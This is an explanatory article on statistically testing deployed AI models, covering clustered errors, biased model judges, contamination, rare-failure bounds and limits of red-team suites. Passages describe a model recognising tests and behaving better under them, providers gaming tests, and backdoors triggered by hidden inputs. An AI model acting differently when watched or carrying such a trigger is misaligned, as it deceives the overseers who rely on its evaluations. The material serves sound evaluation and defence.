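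Correlations of this size occur in real test sets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors calculated with and without allowing for groups. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and allowing for the groups made its standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, so its questions carry as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio varies between test sets, and was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, so a deployer should measure the effect on its own test set.

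Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, put each of 120 prompts to four models five times. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Collecting more letters from the same templates helps very little. If the insurer has 200 templates and increases its test set from 10 letters per template to 100, it has 20,000 letters, but they provide only about as much information as 650 independent ones. The insurer would do better to look for letters from new templates.

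In a paired test, only correlation between the changes matters. A template's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both versions, but an update that breaks one template can cause ten flips at once. In the insurer's earlier comparison, accuracy fell by 1 point with a standard error of 0.5 points. If the changes have a ρ of 0.3 within groups of 10, the standard error rises to 0.96 points and the p-value rises from about 0.03 to 0.15.

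Miller gives a formula for this case. For each group, the deployer takes the change in each item's score, subtracts the average change over the whole test set, adds up the results and squares the total. The deployer then adds the squares for all groups, takes the square root and divides by the number of items in the test set. The result is the standard error. The permutation test described earlier also works if the deployer reverses the signs of all the score changes in a group together.

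Another option is a statistical model that assumes the same correlation within every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing this model's result with Miller's, because a difference can indicate that the correlation is much stronger within some groups than others.

These corrections are less reliable when there are few groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on texts by different people, with a ρ of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, one type of 95% interval, corrected for the design effect, covered the true value 93.0% of the time. Correcting for the small number of people as well raised this to 94.7%. This second correction multiplies the effective sample size by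 (1.96/t)², where t comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. For 20 people, t is 2.09, so the effective sample size shrinks by 12%.

### Errors in scoring

A test's scoring method can make a change in format look like a loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, GPT-4's June version had started to add text around the code, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code was correct in the first version of their study. The drop matters to a deployer whose software runs the output automatically, but it may not matter to a programmer who copies out the code by hand.

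Wrong labels in the test set also distort the result. If 3% of the insurer's letters have the wrong label, a perfect model would score 97%. Wrong labels can even make an improvement look like a loss. If a clerk labelled a complaint as a claim and the old version made the same mistake, an updated version that sorts the letter correctly scores worse on that letter.

To remove such errors from a paired test, the insurer needs to recheck only the labels of letters that the two versions sorted differently, not all 2,000. A letter that both versions sorted the same way cannot be a flip, whatever its correct label. Whoever rechecks the labels should not know which version gave which answer.

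### When a language model is the judge

A language model that judges summaries, as in Li's monitor, also makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 85% of wrong ones (its specificity). If the true accuracy is θ, the share of answers it accepts is

p = 0.95θ + 0.15(1 − θ) = 0.15 + 0.80θ

A true accuracy of 90% appears as 87.0%, and one of 88% as 85.4%, so a 2-point drop appears as 1.6 points. The measured drop is 0.80 times the true drop, where 0.80 is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1 (Youden's J).

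The number of items needed to detect a drop grows with the square of this shrinkage, here by a factor of 1/0.8² = 1.56. With 5% flips, the insurer would need about 1,210 items instead of 770 to detect a 2-point drop.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors add no flips. If its errors on the two versions' answers are independent, the flip rate rises from 5% to about 14% and the insurer needs about 3,490 items. The insurer could run the judge several times on each answer, but this helps less than independent verdicts would, because repeated verdicts on the same answer are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts to account for this correlation.

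A deployer can correct for a judge's known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the formula above to get

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/J

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers marked by both people and the judge. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both the test set and the calibration set.

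The correction may not be worth the effort. If people mark 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to calibrate the insurer's judge, the judge then marks 2,000 answers, and 90% of answers are truly right, the standard error of the corrected figure is 2.7 points. Calibrating with more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues recommend in such a case, reduces it to 2.3. But if people marked 200 random answers and the insurer didn't use the judge, the standard error would be 2.1 points. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark based on people's preferences between models, Lee and colleagues also found that human marking alone was more precise than any of seven calibrated judges. On another benchmark, a calibrated judge could be more precise.

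The judge can also be more accurate on one version's answers than on the other's. Suppose an update lowers the model's true accuracy from 90% to 88% and makes its mistakes harder to spot, so the judge rejects only 70% of them instead of 85%. The share of accepted answers then rises from 87.0% to 87.2%. Li's method of having the judge re-score a fixed set of items would not reveal this, because the judge has not changed.

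Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this. Two judges marked answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology and mathematics questions. Youden's J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and the model. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying Lee and colleagues' correction with the same calibration for both models widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points. All four confidence intervals excluded zero, so each result wrongly appeared to be firm evidence that Qwen was more accurate.

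Calibrating the judge separately for each model helped. A method like the one Zhang and colleagues use for monitoring, which adjusts the judge's average by its error on human-marked answers, correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead as about 14 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. For the insurer, this means having people mark some summaries from both versions before relying on the judge to compare them.

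### Different behaviour in tests and in use

Test results are too high if the model was trained on the test questions and answers. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this problem, called contamination, among three hard problems in evaluating language models. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because anyone can copy them into training data. The insurer's letters are private, but the insurer sends them to the provider each time it runs the test. The risk is smaller because the insurer does not send the correct answers, though the provider could still label the letters and train on them.

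Suppose an update reduces accuracy on new letters from 90% to 86%, but half of the test letters have leaked and the model now sorts 98% of those correctly. Its accuracy on the test set is then 92%, so a 4-point loss looks like a 2-point gain. The paired test can't reveal the error, because the model does sort the leaked letters more accurately than before.

To detect a leak, the insurer can set aside a random part of its labelled letters at the start and send them to the provider only when it wants to run this check. If accuracy on the other letters is significantly higher than on these, the model has probably trained on some of the test set. Comparing about 220 unused letters with 2,000 used ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gap in the example. The insurer can use each unused letter for only one check, so each later check needs new ones. It should also ask for a contract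 that bars the provider from training on the insurer's requests.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) measures this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals. The probe classed 14.8% of a set of test prompts as resembling actual use. This rose to 26.4% after the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, compared with 15.1% after random rewriting. The probe still classed most of the realistic versions as tests.

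These figures do not measure how much the model's behaviour would differ in use, because a model can carry a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary requests without acting on it. A deployer with black-box access can't run the probe and can only compare results. If a model recognised 85% of the test items as tests, and was right on 95% of the inputs it recognised as tests and 85% of all others, its measured accuracy would be 93.5%, but its accuracy in use would be 85%.

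A provider could also recognise test queries and answer them differently from other queries. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of engineered test results.

The best remedy is to measure accuracy on actual work, using the random checks of sorted letters recommended earlier. Neither the model nor the provider can identify in advance which letters the insurer will check, and a random sample follows the operational profile. Checking 400 letters estimates accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. The insurer can also save these letters and the model's outputs for a later paired test. After an update, the insurer should resend the letters mixed in with the ordinary post, from the same account and with the same instructions, so that they do not stand out as a test.

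## How many tests does it take to find a rare failure?

The random checks of real letters recommended in the last section give a good estimate of overall accuracy. But they can easily miss a rare failure, one so unlikely on each use that a test set of ordinary size will probably not contain it. Suppose the insurer's model sometimes sorts a letter from a court into "everything else", where it may go unread until a deadline has passed. If this happens to one letter in 1,000, an insurer that receives 50,000 letters a month will misfile about 50 of them, but a check of 400 random letters has a 67% chance of finding none.

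### The rule of three

If the failure occurs with probability p on each letter, a single letter is free of it with probability 1 − p. For n independent letters, the probability that all of them are free of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 400, this gives the 67% above.

The insurer needs to reason in the other direction, from a clean result to a limit on p. It can rule out any failure rate that would have made a clean result improbable. For 95% confidence, it looks for the rate at which the probability of a clean result is exactly 5%:

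(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the insurer tests 400 letters and finds no failures, the bound is 0.75%, so it could still be misfiling up to about 370 letters a month.

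Solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed. The last column of the table assumes that a person takes 30 seconds to check each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time spent checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 250 hours |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 25 million hours |

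These numbers apply only if the test finds no failures. One failure in 2,995 letters raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. A test that allows no failures therefore often rejects models that meet the limit. A model that fails on one letter in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 2,995 letters without a failure. If the insurer decides in advance to test about 10,500 letters and accept up to five failures, the same model has a 57% chance of passing, and a pass still rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

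A deployer that receives confidence scores can also choose its decision threshold so that the model passes. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) do this for software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. They set the threshold just above the highest age the software estimates for anyone under 18 in the test set, and shop staff check everyone whose estimated age is below it. In a simulation, increasing the number of under-18s from 60 to 1,500 raised the threshold from 23.4 to 25.1 years and reduced the share of adults who got through without a check from 82% to 77%.

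With a random sample and a single threshold, choosing the threshold after the test does not make the software look more reliable than it is, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues caution that it could. More than a share p of all under-18s can lie above the threshold only if the sample includes nobody from the highest-scoring share p, which again has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital could therefore lower its threshold for flagging pneumonia until the model catches all of 299 randomly chosen cases. It could then be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of cases, but there would be more false alarms among healthy patients.

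### What a clean red-team result supports

Red-team test suites are sets of prompts written to provoke harmful answers from a language model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, applies the formulas above to eight of them. Seven have more than the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time, and the 520 in AdvBench would produce none 59% of the time. If none of the AdvBench prompts produces a harmful answer, that result supports only an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about 1 in 174.

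The paper also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind, which is much less for rare harms than for common ones. Suppose a customer thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to 44%.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate, a tester needs about 3,680 prompts for each version. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

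A test with no failures is also weaker evidence when its prompts were written from the same template. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between groups of prompts. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, this model would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 0.8%.

The tester must also report whether it counted prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, could be anything from 0.24%, if each of those 4 prompts led to one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. These rates apply to prompts like those in the suite, not to the deployer's operational profile.

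### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers black-box testing of flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so an engineer testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

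The wait is so long partly because flight software may process ten inputs a second, which makes the failure limit for each input about 3 in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculate a wait of only 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. The insurer has the same problem because its model can sort letters much faster than a clerk can check them.

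Repairing faults as they appear does not make such low rates testable. In data used by Butler and Finelli, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They observed that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its reliability requirements. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the earlier paper.

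A long clean record also gives limited assurance about future performance. Suppose that, before testing, a deployer considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. So if the insurer has seen 3,000 letters without a failure, it has only about an even chance of seeing none in the next 3,000.

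A second safeguard can make the system safer without any change to the model. The insurer could, for example, search every letter for the word "court" and send any matches to its lawyers. If the model misfiles one court letter in 1,000 and the search misses one in 1,000, only one in a million gets past both, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because a faint scan could easily cause both to miss the same letter. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running several separately written programs and taking a vote. To confirm a joint failure rate of one in a million by testing, the insurer would again need 3 million court letters.

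### Approaching a failure in small steps

Deployers can sometimes run fewer tests if they have information beyond a count of failures, such as the program's source code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random tests with an analysis of the code and needs up to 100 times fewer runs than random testing alone. Deployers with black-box access can't use this method because they have no code to analyse.

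Testers can also use the model's confidence scores. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) does this with a form of importance splitting, a technique that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The method tests whether random noise on a single input, such as one X-ray, causes an error with a probability below a set limit. It scores each noisy copy of the input by subtracting the model's confidence in the right label from its highest confidence in a wrong one, so the score is above zero when the model errs.

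1. Make ten noisy copies of the X-ray at random and calculate their scores.
2. Discard the copy with the lowest score, which is the furthest from an error. Its score becomes the floor.
3. Replace it with a duplicate of one of the other nine. Alter the duplicate's noise slightly, say 40 times in a row, and keep each alteration only if the score stays above the floor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model errs on all ten copies or the number of rounds reaches a maximum fixed in advance.

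Each round removes roughly the safest tenth of the remaining noise patterns. After k rounds, the ten copies are a sample from the riskiest 0.9ᵏ of all noise patterns. If the model errs on all ten after 100 rounds, the failure probability is about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or one in 38,000. If the model still doesn't err on all ten after 267 rounds, the hospital can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10 billion.

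Those 267 rounds take about 10,700 requests, whereas reaching the same conclusion by counting would take 46 billion tests without a failure. The difference grows as the limit falls, because the number of rounds rises only logarithmically. For a limit of one in 10³⁰, the maximum is 754 rounds.

The deployer needs a continuous score for every request, so the method can't work on a service that returns only labels or text. It also needs a mathematical model of the inputs, because each small alteration must turn one typical noise pattern into another. Engineers can write such a model for sensor noise but not for the insurer's post, so the method can't estimate how often the network misfiles letters in general. The deployer must also send the requests in sequence, because each alteration depends on the previous score.

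The method can also approve an input range that contains failures. Tit and colleagues compared it with an exact method on 225 cases involving small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It approved all 107 cases that the exact method had proved safe, but also nine that the exact method had not certified. They attribute these nine errors to their limit of one in 10⁵⁰ not being low enough. But these networks have only five inputs, so a failing region that small would cover roughly a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems at least as likely that the search sometimes ended in the wrong part of the input space.

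This could also happen with the X-ray in the earlier example, where one noise pattern in 2,000 hides a decisive spot. If the model's confidence stays high until the spot disappears, the scores won't show which patterns are close to hiding it. The search may then follow a different group of patterns and miss the failure.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Language models can be given a different kind of score, which is the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer. A prompt may produce safe answers hundreds of times before it produces a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure this probability on a small set of prompts and predict how high it will be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

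Suppose the insurer also uses a language model to draft replies, and worries that it will promise to pay a claim nobody has approved. The insurer measures the probability p of such a promise for each of 1,000 letters and ranks the letters by p. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the riskiest letters, ln(−ln p) falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of letters. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of letters.

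Suppose that on the fitted line the riskiest letter in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on this line it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in letters. The table shows the resulting forecast.

| Number of letters | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
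| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

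Most deployers couldn't measure such small probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text. A deployer can't do this calculation with a hosted service that returns only its most probable tokens. Estimating a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling would take millions of requests for each letter. The insurer also has to define the failure in advance.

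The forecast also holds only if the pattern among the ten riskiest test letters continues among much rarer ones. Suppose one letter in 20,000 quotes an old policy that did guarantee payment, and the model repeats the guarantee every time. A sample of 1,000 letters will probably contain no such letter, and the failure can't be predicted from the other letters. RoMA's fitted curve has the same weakness. Jones and colleagues did check their forecasts on sets up to 900 times larger than the samples they used, but they also assume that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as those in use.

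### Kinds of failure not yet seen

The insurer can prepare for failures it knows about, for example with the search for court letters, but not for kinds of failure it has never seen. It can estimate their total probability with a classic method from the study of animal species, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals observed. If the insurer checks 2,000 letters and finds 30 kinds of error that each occurred only once, the probability that the next letter shows a new kind of error is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

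The insurer would probably want to look at this figure repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough, which again invites false conclusions. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, a paper from November 2026, replace the estimate with an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. They use bets like those in the section on continuous monitoring. To show that new kinds of failure occur in fewer than 5% of letters, the insurer multiplies its money after each letter by

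1 + λ(0.05 − Z)

where Z is 1 if the letter shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = ½, the multiplier is 0.525 for a letter with a new kind of failure and 1.025 for any other letter. If new kinds still occur in at least 5% of letters, the insurer can't expect to win. It can therefore claim a rate below 5% once it has €20, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

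New kinds of failure are common at first, so Li and colleagues divide the money among many starting dates, as Farran does, and also among many bet sizes. The method works because the probability of finding a new kind can only fall as the list of known kinds grows, so once it drops below 5%, it stays below 5%.

Researchers tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. A language model had identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of sessions would contain a new kind of failure. This is a weak conclusion after so much testing, especially as only about 15% of sessions showed any failure. With a cheap automatic judge, people needed to check only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

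The result depends heavily on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds. The insurer will keep finding new kinds if it treats every misread surname as one, but it will find nothing new after the first error if its only category is "sorted wrongly". Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing safeguards would not have dealt with it.

The bound also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. An unseen kind of failure that affects one letter in 10,000 hardly changes the total, even if it could bankrupt the insurer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

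### A steady average that hides a failing group

A failure that is rare overall can be common in a small group of inputs. Suppose that 5% of the insurer's letters are handwritten in French, and that its model sorts 90% of letters correctly in every group. After an update, it sorts only 52% of the handwritten French letters correctly but 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 0.05 × 52% + 0.95 × 92% = 90%, but nearly half of the handwritten French letters now go to the wrong desk. A random check of 400 letters would include only about 20 handwritten French ones.

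A clerk who suspected a problem with French handwriting would check those letters first, then follow up whatever she found. This is efficient, but it breaks the rules of ordinary tests, because she chooses letters in the light of earlier results and stops when she likes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe what an auditor can validly conclude from such a search. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a stated share of inputs, 5% in their experiments, and on which accuracy is below a stated threshold. They then test two null hypotheses:

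- The model's null is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will lead to a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and stay on it from then on.

To test the model's null, the auditor bets against it. For each case, she chooses a group and then receives a random letter from it. Suppose the accuracy threshold is 80% and she bets that accuracy in the group is 50%. An error multiplies her money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If accuracy is at least 80% in every group, she can't expect to make money, whichever groups she chooses, so the €20 threshold is still valid. If she checks 20 handwritten French letters and finds nine errors, her initial €1 becomes 2.5⁹ × 0.625¹¹, or about €22, and she can reject the model's null.

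This rejection means that the model has a failure mode, but it doesn't establish exactly which letters belong to that failure mode or how low the model's accuracy is on them. She must also pick the letters within each group at random, because she could win the bet against any model by handpicking letters she already knows it gets wrong.

The auditor's null takes longer to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with her last few cases. From case m onwards, she bets that accuracy in the groups she chooses is above the 80% threshold, say 95%. Each correct answer then multiplies her money by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so 18 correct answers in a row bring her total above €20. Rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this particular audit. If neither bet reaches €20,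 the audit is inconclusive.

A pass shows little about a model if the auditor is weak. Zhou and colleagues simulated models that did badly on some chemistry questions. An auditor that knew where the fault was needed only about 15 to 25 cases to prove it, but auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty models. These passes were formally correct because the plans would not have led to the fault, but a customer could easily take them as proof that the models were sound. A pass comes close to such proof only if the auditor's method is certain to find any failure mode eventually and the budget is large.

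The researchers also audited a system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their adaptive auditor, a program that used each result to choose what to check next, was not given the categories. It still checked the least accurate ones most often, and it needed fewer notes to prove the fault than every other method except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

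A pass covers only groups of at least the minimum size. If the minimum is 5% and letters from courts make up 1% of the insurer's post, they are too small a group to count as a failure mode, so the model could pass the audit even if it misfiled every one of them. The insurer can lower the minimum, but the auditor then has many more groups to search.

The insurer can measure how often an auditor notices a fault by secretly changing the model's answers for one kind of letter before the auditor sees them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to use the result. Suppose the auditor reports a fault in 90% of audits of a faulty model and in 10% of audits of a sound one. An audit that finds nothing then divides the odds of a fault by (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the auditor instead reports faults in 85% of audits of sound models, an audit that finds nothing divides the odds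 by only 1.5. The paper counts a whole audit as one trial, however many letters the auditor reads, because the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to test next. To get more evidence, the insurer needs another audit by someone who hasn't seen the first auditor's findings.

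## Does statistical testing reveal weaknesses an attacker could use?

A failure rate measures how often a model fails on inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses what to send. If one possible letter in a million gets a fraudulent claim past the insurer's model, a fraudster who has found that letter can send it repeatedly, even though honest customers will hardly ever write it.

Some weaknesses arise by accident in training, and attackers exploit them with adversarial examples. Others are backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone put into the model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

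### Random noise and chosen changes

Suppose the hospital's X-rays have 100 × 100 pixels, so each image is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The simplest model for reading them is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is above a threshold. Its decision boundary, the set of points where the output changes, is flat. One healthy patient's X-ray is a distance of 1 from this boundary.

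An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary can move the image straight towards it, and a change of length just over 1 in that direction produces the wrong answer. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.) If the change is spread evenly over the image, each pixel changes by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which a radiologist would probably not notice.

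Random noise of length 10 alters a typical pixel by 0.1, ten times as much as a change of length 1, yet it almost never changes the answer, because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. In 10,000 dimensions, the part of the noise along any given direction has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 1%, of the noise's length. Here the standard deviation is 0.1 and the boundary is 1 away, so the noise crosses it only if this part is at least ten standard deviations above its mean of zero. The probability of that is about 10⁻²³. If the hospital tested a million noisy copies a second, it would expect to wait billions of years for the first error.

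Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the general rule behind this example. In d dimensions, random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that causes an error. They also showed that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen patterns needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one.

| How the change to the X-ray arises | Typical length needed |
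| --- | --- |
| Random noise | About 100 |
| An attacker combines 100 random patterns | About 10 |
| An attacker chooses freely | Just over 1 |

An attacker with only 100 patterns to combine can succeed with a change about as large as noise that almost never causes an error.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the proof covers only boundaries that are nearly flat. The random-noise result applies to the hospital's X-ray only if a ball with a radius of at least 50,000 would fit against the boundary on either side at every point. A deployer can't check this. However, Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for several image networks, which suggests that the boundaries near real images are flat enough for the rule to work. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including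 noise that affects only a few pixels, and its predictions also matched the behaviour of image networks.

The hospital can use the rule in reverse to roughly estimate its exposure to attack. It increases the noise until the network gets about 16% of the noisy copies wrong, then divides the length of the noise by √d, which is 100 here. If the boundary is flat, the result is the distance from the image to the boundary. A small result is a warning, but a large one is only weak reassurance, because a curved boundary may be much closer to the image in a direction the noisy copies didn't cover.

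### Backdoors and accuracy tests

An attacker who installs a backdoor wants the model to work normally for everyone else. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes a public face-recognition network that other researchers had retrained to give an answer of the attacker's choice when a pattern was added to a photo. Its accuracy on the original test photos fell by only 2.35%, though a footnote gives the loss as 2.60%.

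A paired test could easily detect a loss of 2.35 percentage points, but an attack can reduce accuracy by less than this. Le Merrer and Trédan also tested two backdoored versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The original network's accuracy was 93.97%, and the backdoored versions scored 93.40% and 93.69%. The table shows how a paired test would perform on losses of these sizes at a false alarm rate of 5%, assuming that 5% of the items flip.

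| Loss of accuracy | Chance that 2,000 items reveal it | Items needed for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.35 points | 99.9% | 560 |
| 0.57 points | 31% | 9,520 |
| 0.28 points | 14% | 39,400 |
| None | 5%, all false alarms | No number is enough |

The deployer also needs results from before the tampering. If the hospital bought a model that already had a backdoor, it would record 93.4% as the normal accuracy in its first test.

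Comparing outputs can be much more sensitive than comparing accuracy. In the two backdoored digit networks, about 5% of randomly chosen test images received a different label, although accuracy hardly changed. If the network always gives the same answer to the same image, a tester who tried 86 random test images would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one changed label.

Le Merrer and Trédan reduced this number with images of random black and white pixels. About 45% of these received a different label, so eight would be enough. Their explanation is that whoever retrains a network tries to preserve its answers on realistic images, which keeps the decision boundaries near those images roughly in place, but the boundaries elsewhere can move. A deployer can make these images knowing only the input format. Two other methods in the paper need the original network's weights or architecture, so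 they suit a provider that wants to check devices it has already sold.

All these methods detect side effects of the tampering, and a legitimate update can have the same side effects. They may also miss a change that is small enough. When the researchers set only the smallest weights in one network to zero, its accuracy on 10,000 test images stayed at 98.49%, and they found no input that revealed the change.

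Finding the trigger itself by random testing is close to hopeless. If the trigger occurs by chance in one input in a billion, the probability that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000 ≈ 99.99%

At 600,000 letters a year, the insurer would meet this trigger by accident about once in 1,700 years, but an attacker can put it in every letter. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the insurer can correctly put the failure rate for ordinary letters below about 1 in 33,000, but this bound doesn't apply to letters from someone who knows the trigger. Researchers have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors can't be detected, in certain cases even by someone who can read the weights.

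### When the test data lacks the trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong an assessor can go when a trigger is rare in testing but common in use. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The assessor draws m test inputs at random, and each contains the trigger with a probability of at most ε.
- In actual use, the trigger appears with a probability of at least δ.
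- Without the trigger, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. With it, the two models' outputs never coincide.
- The assessor sees only outputs and has no data from actual use.

L is the difference between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on those without it. Whatever method the assessor uses to estimate the model's risk in use, its average error will be at least

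(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one.

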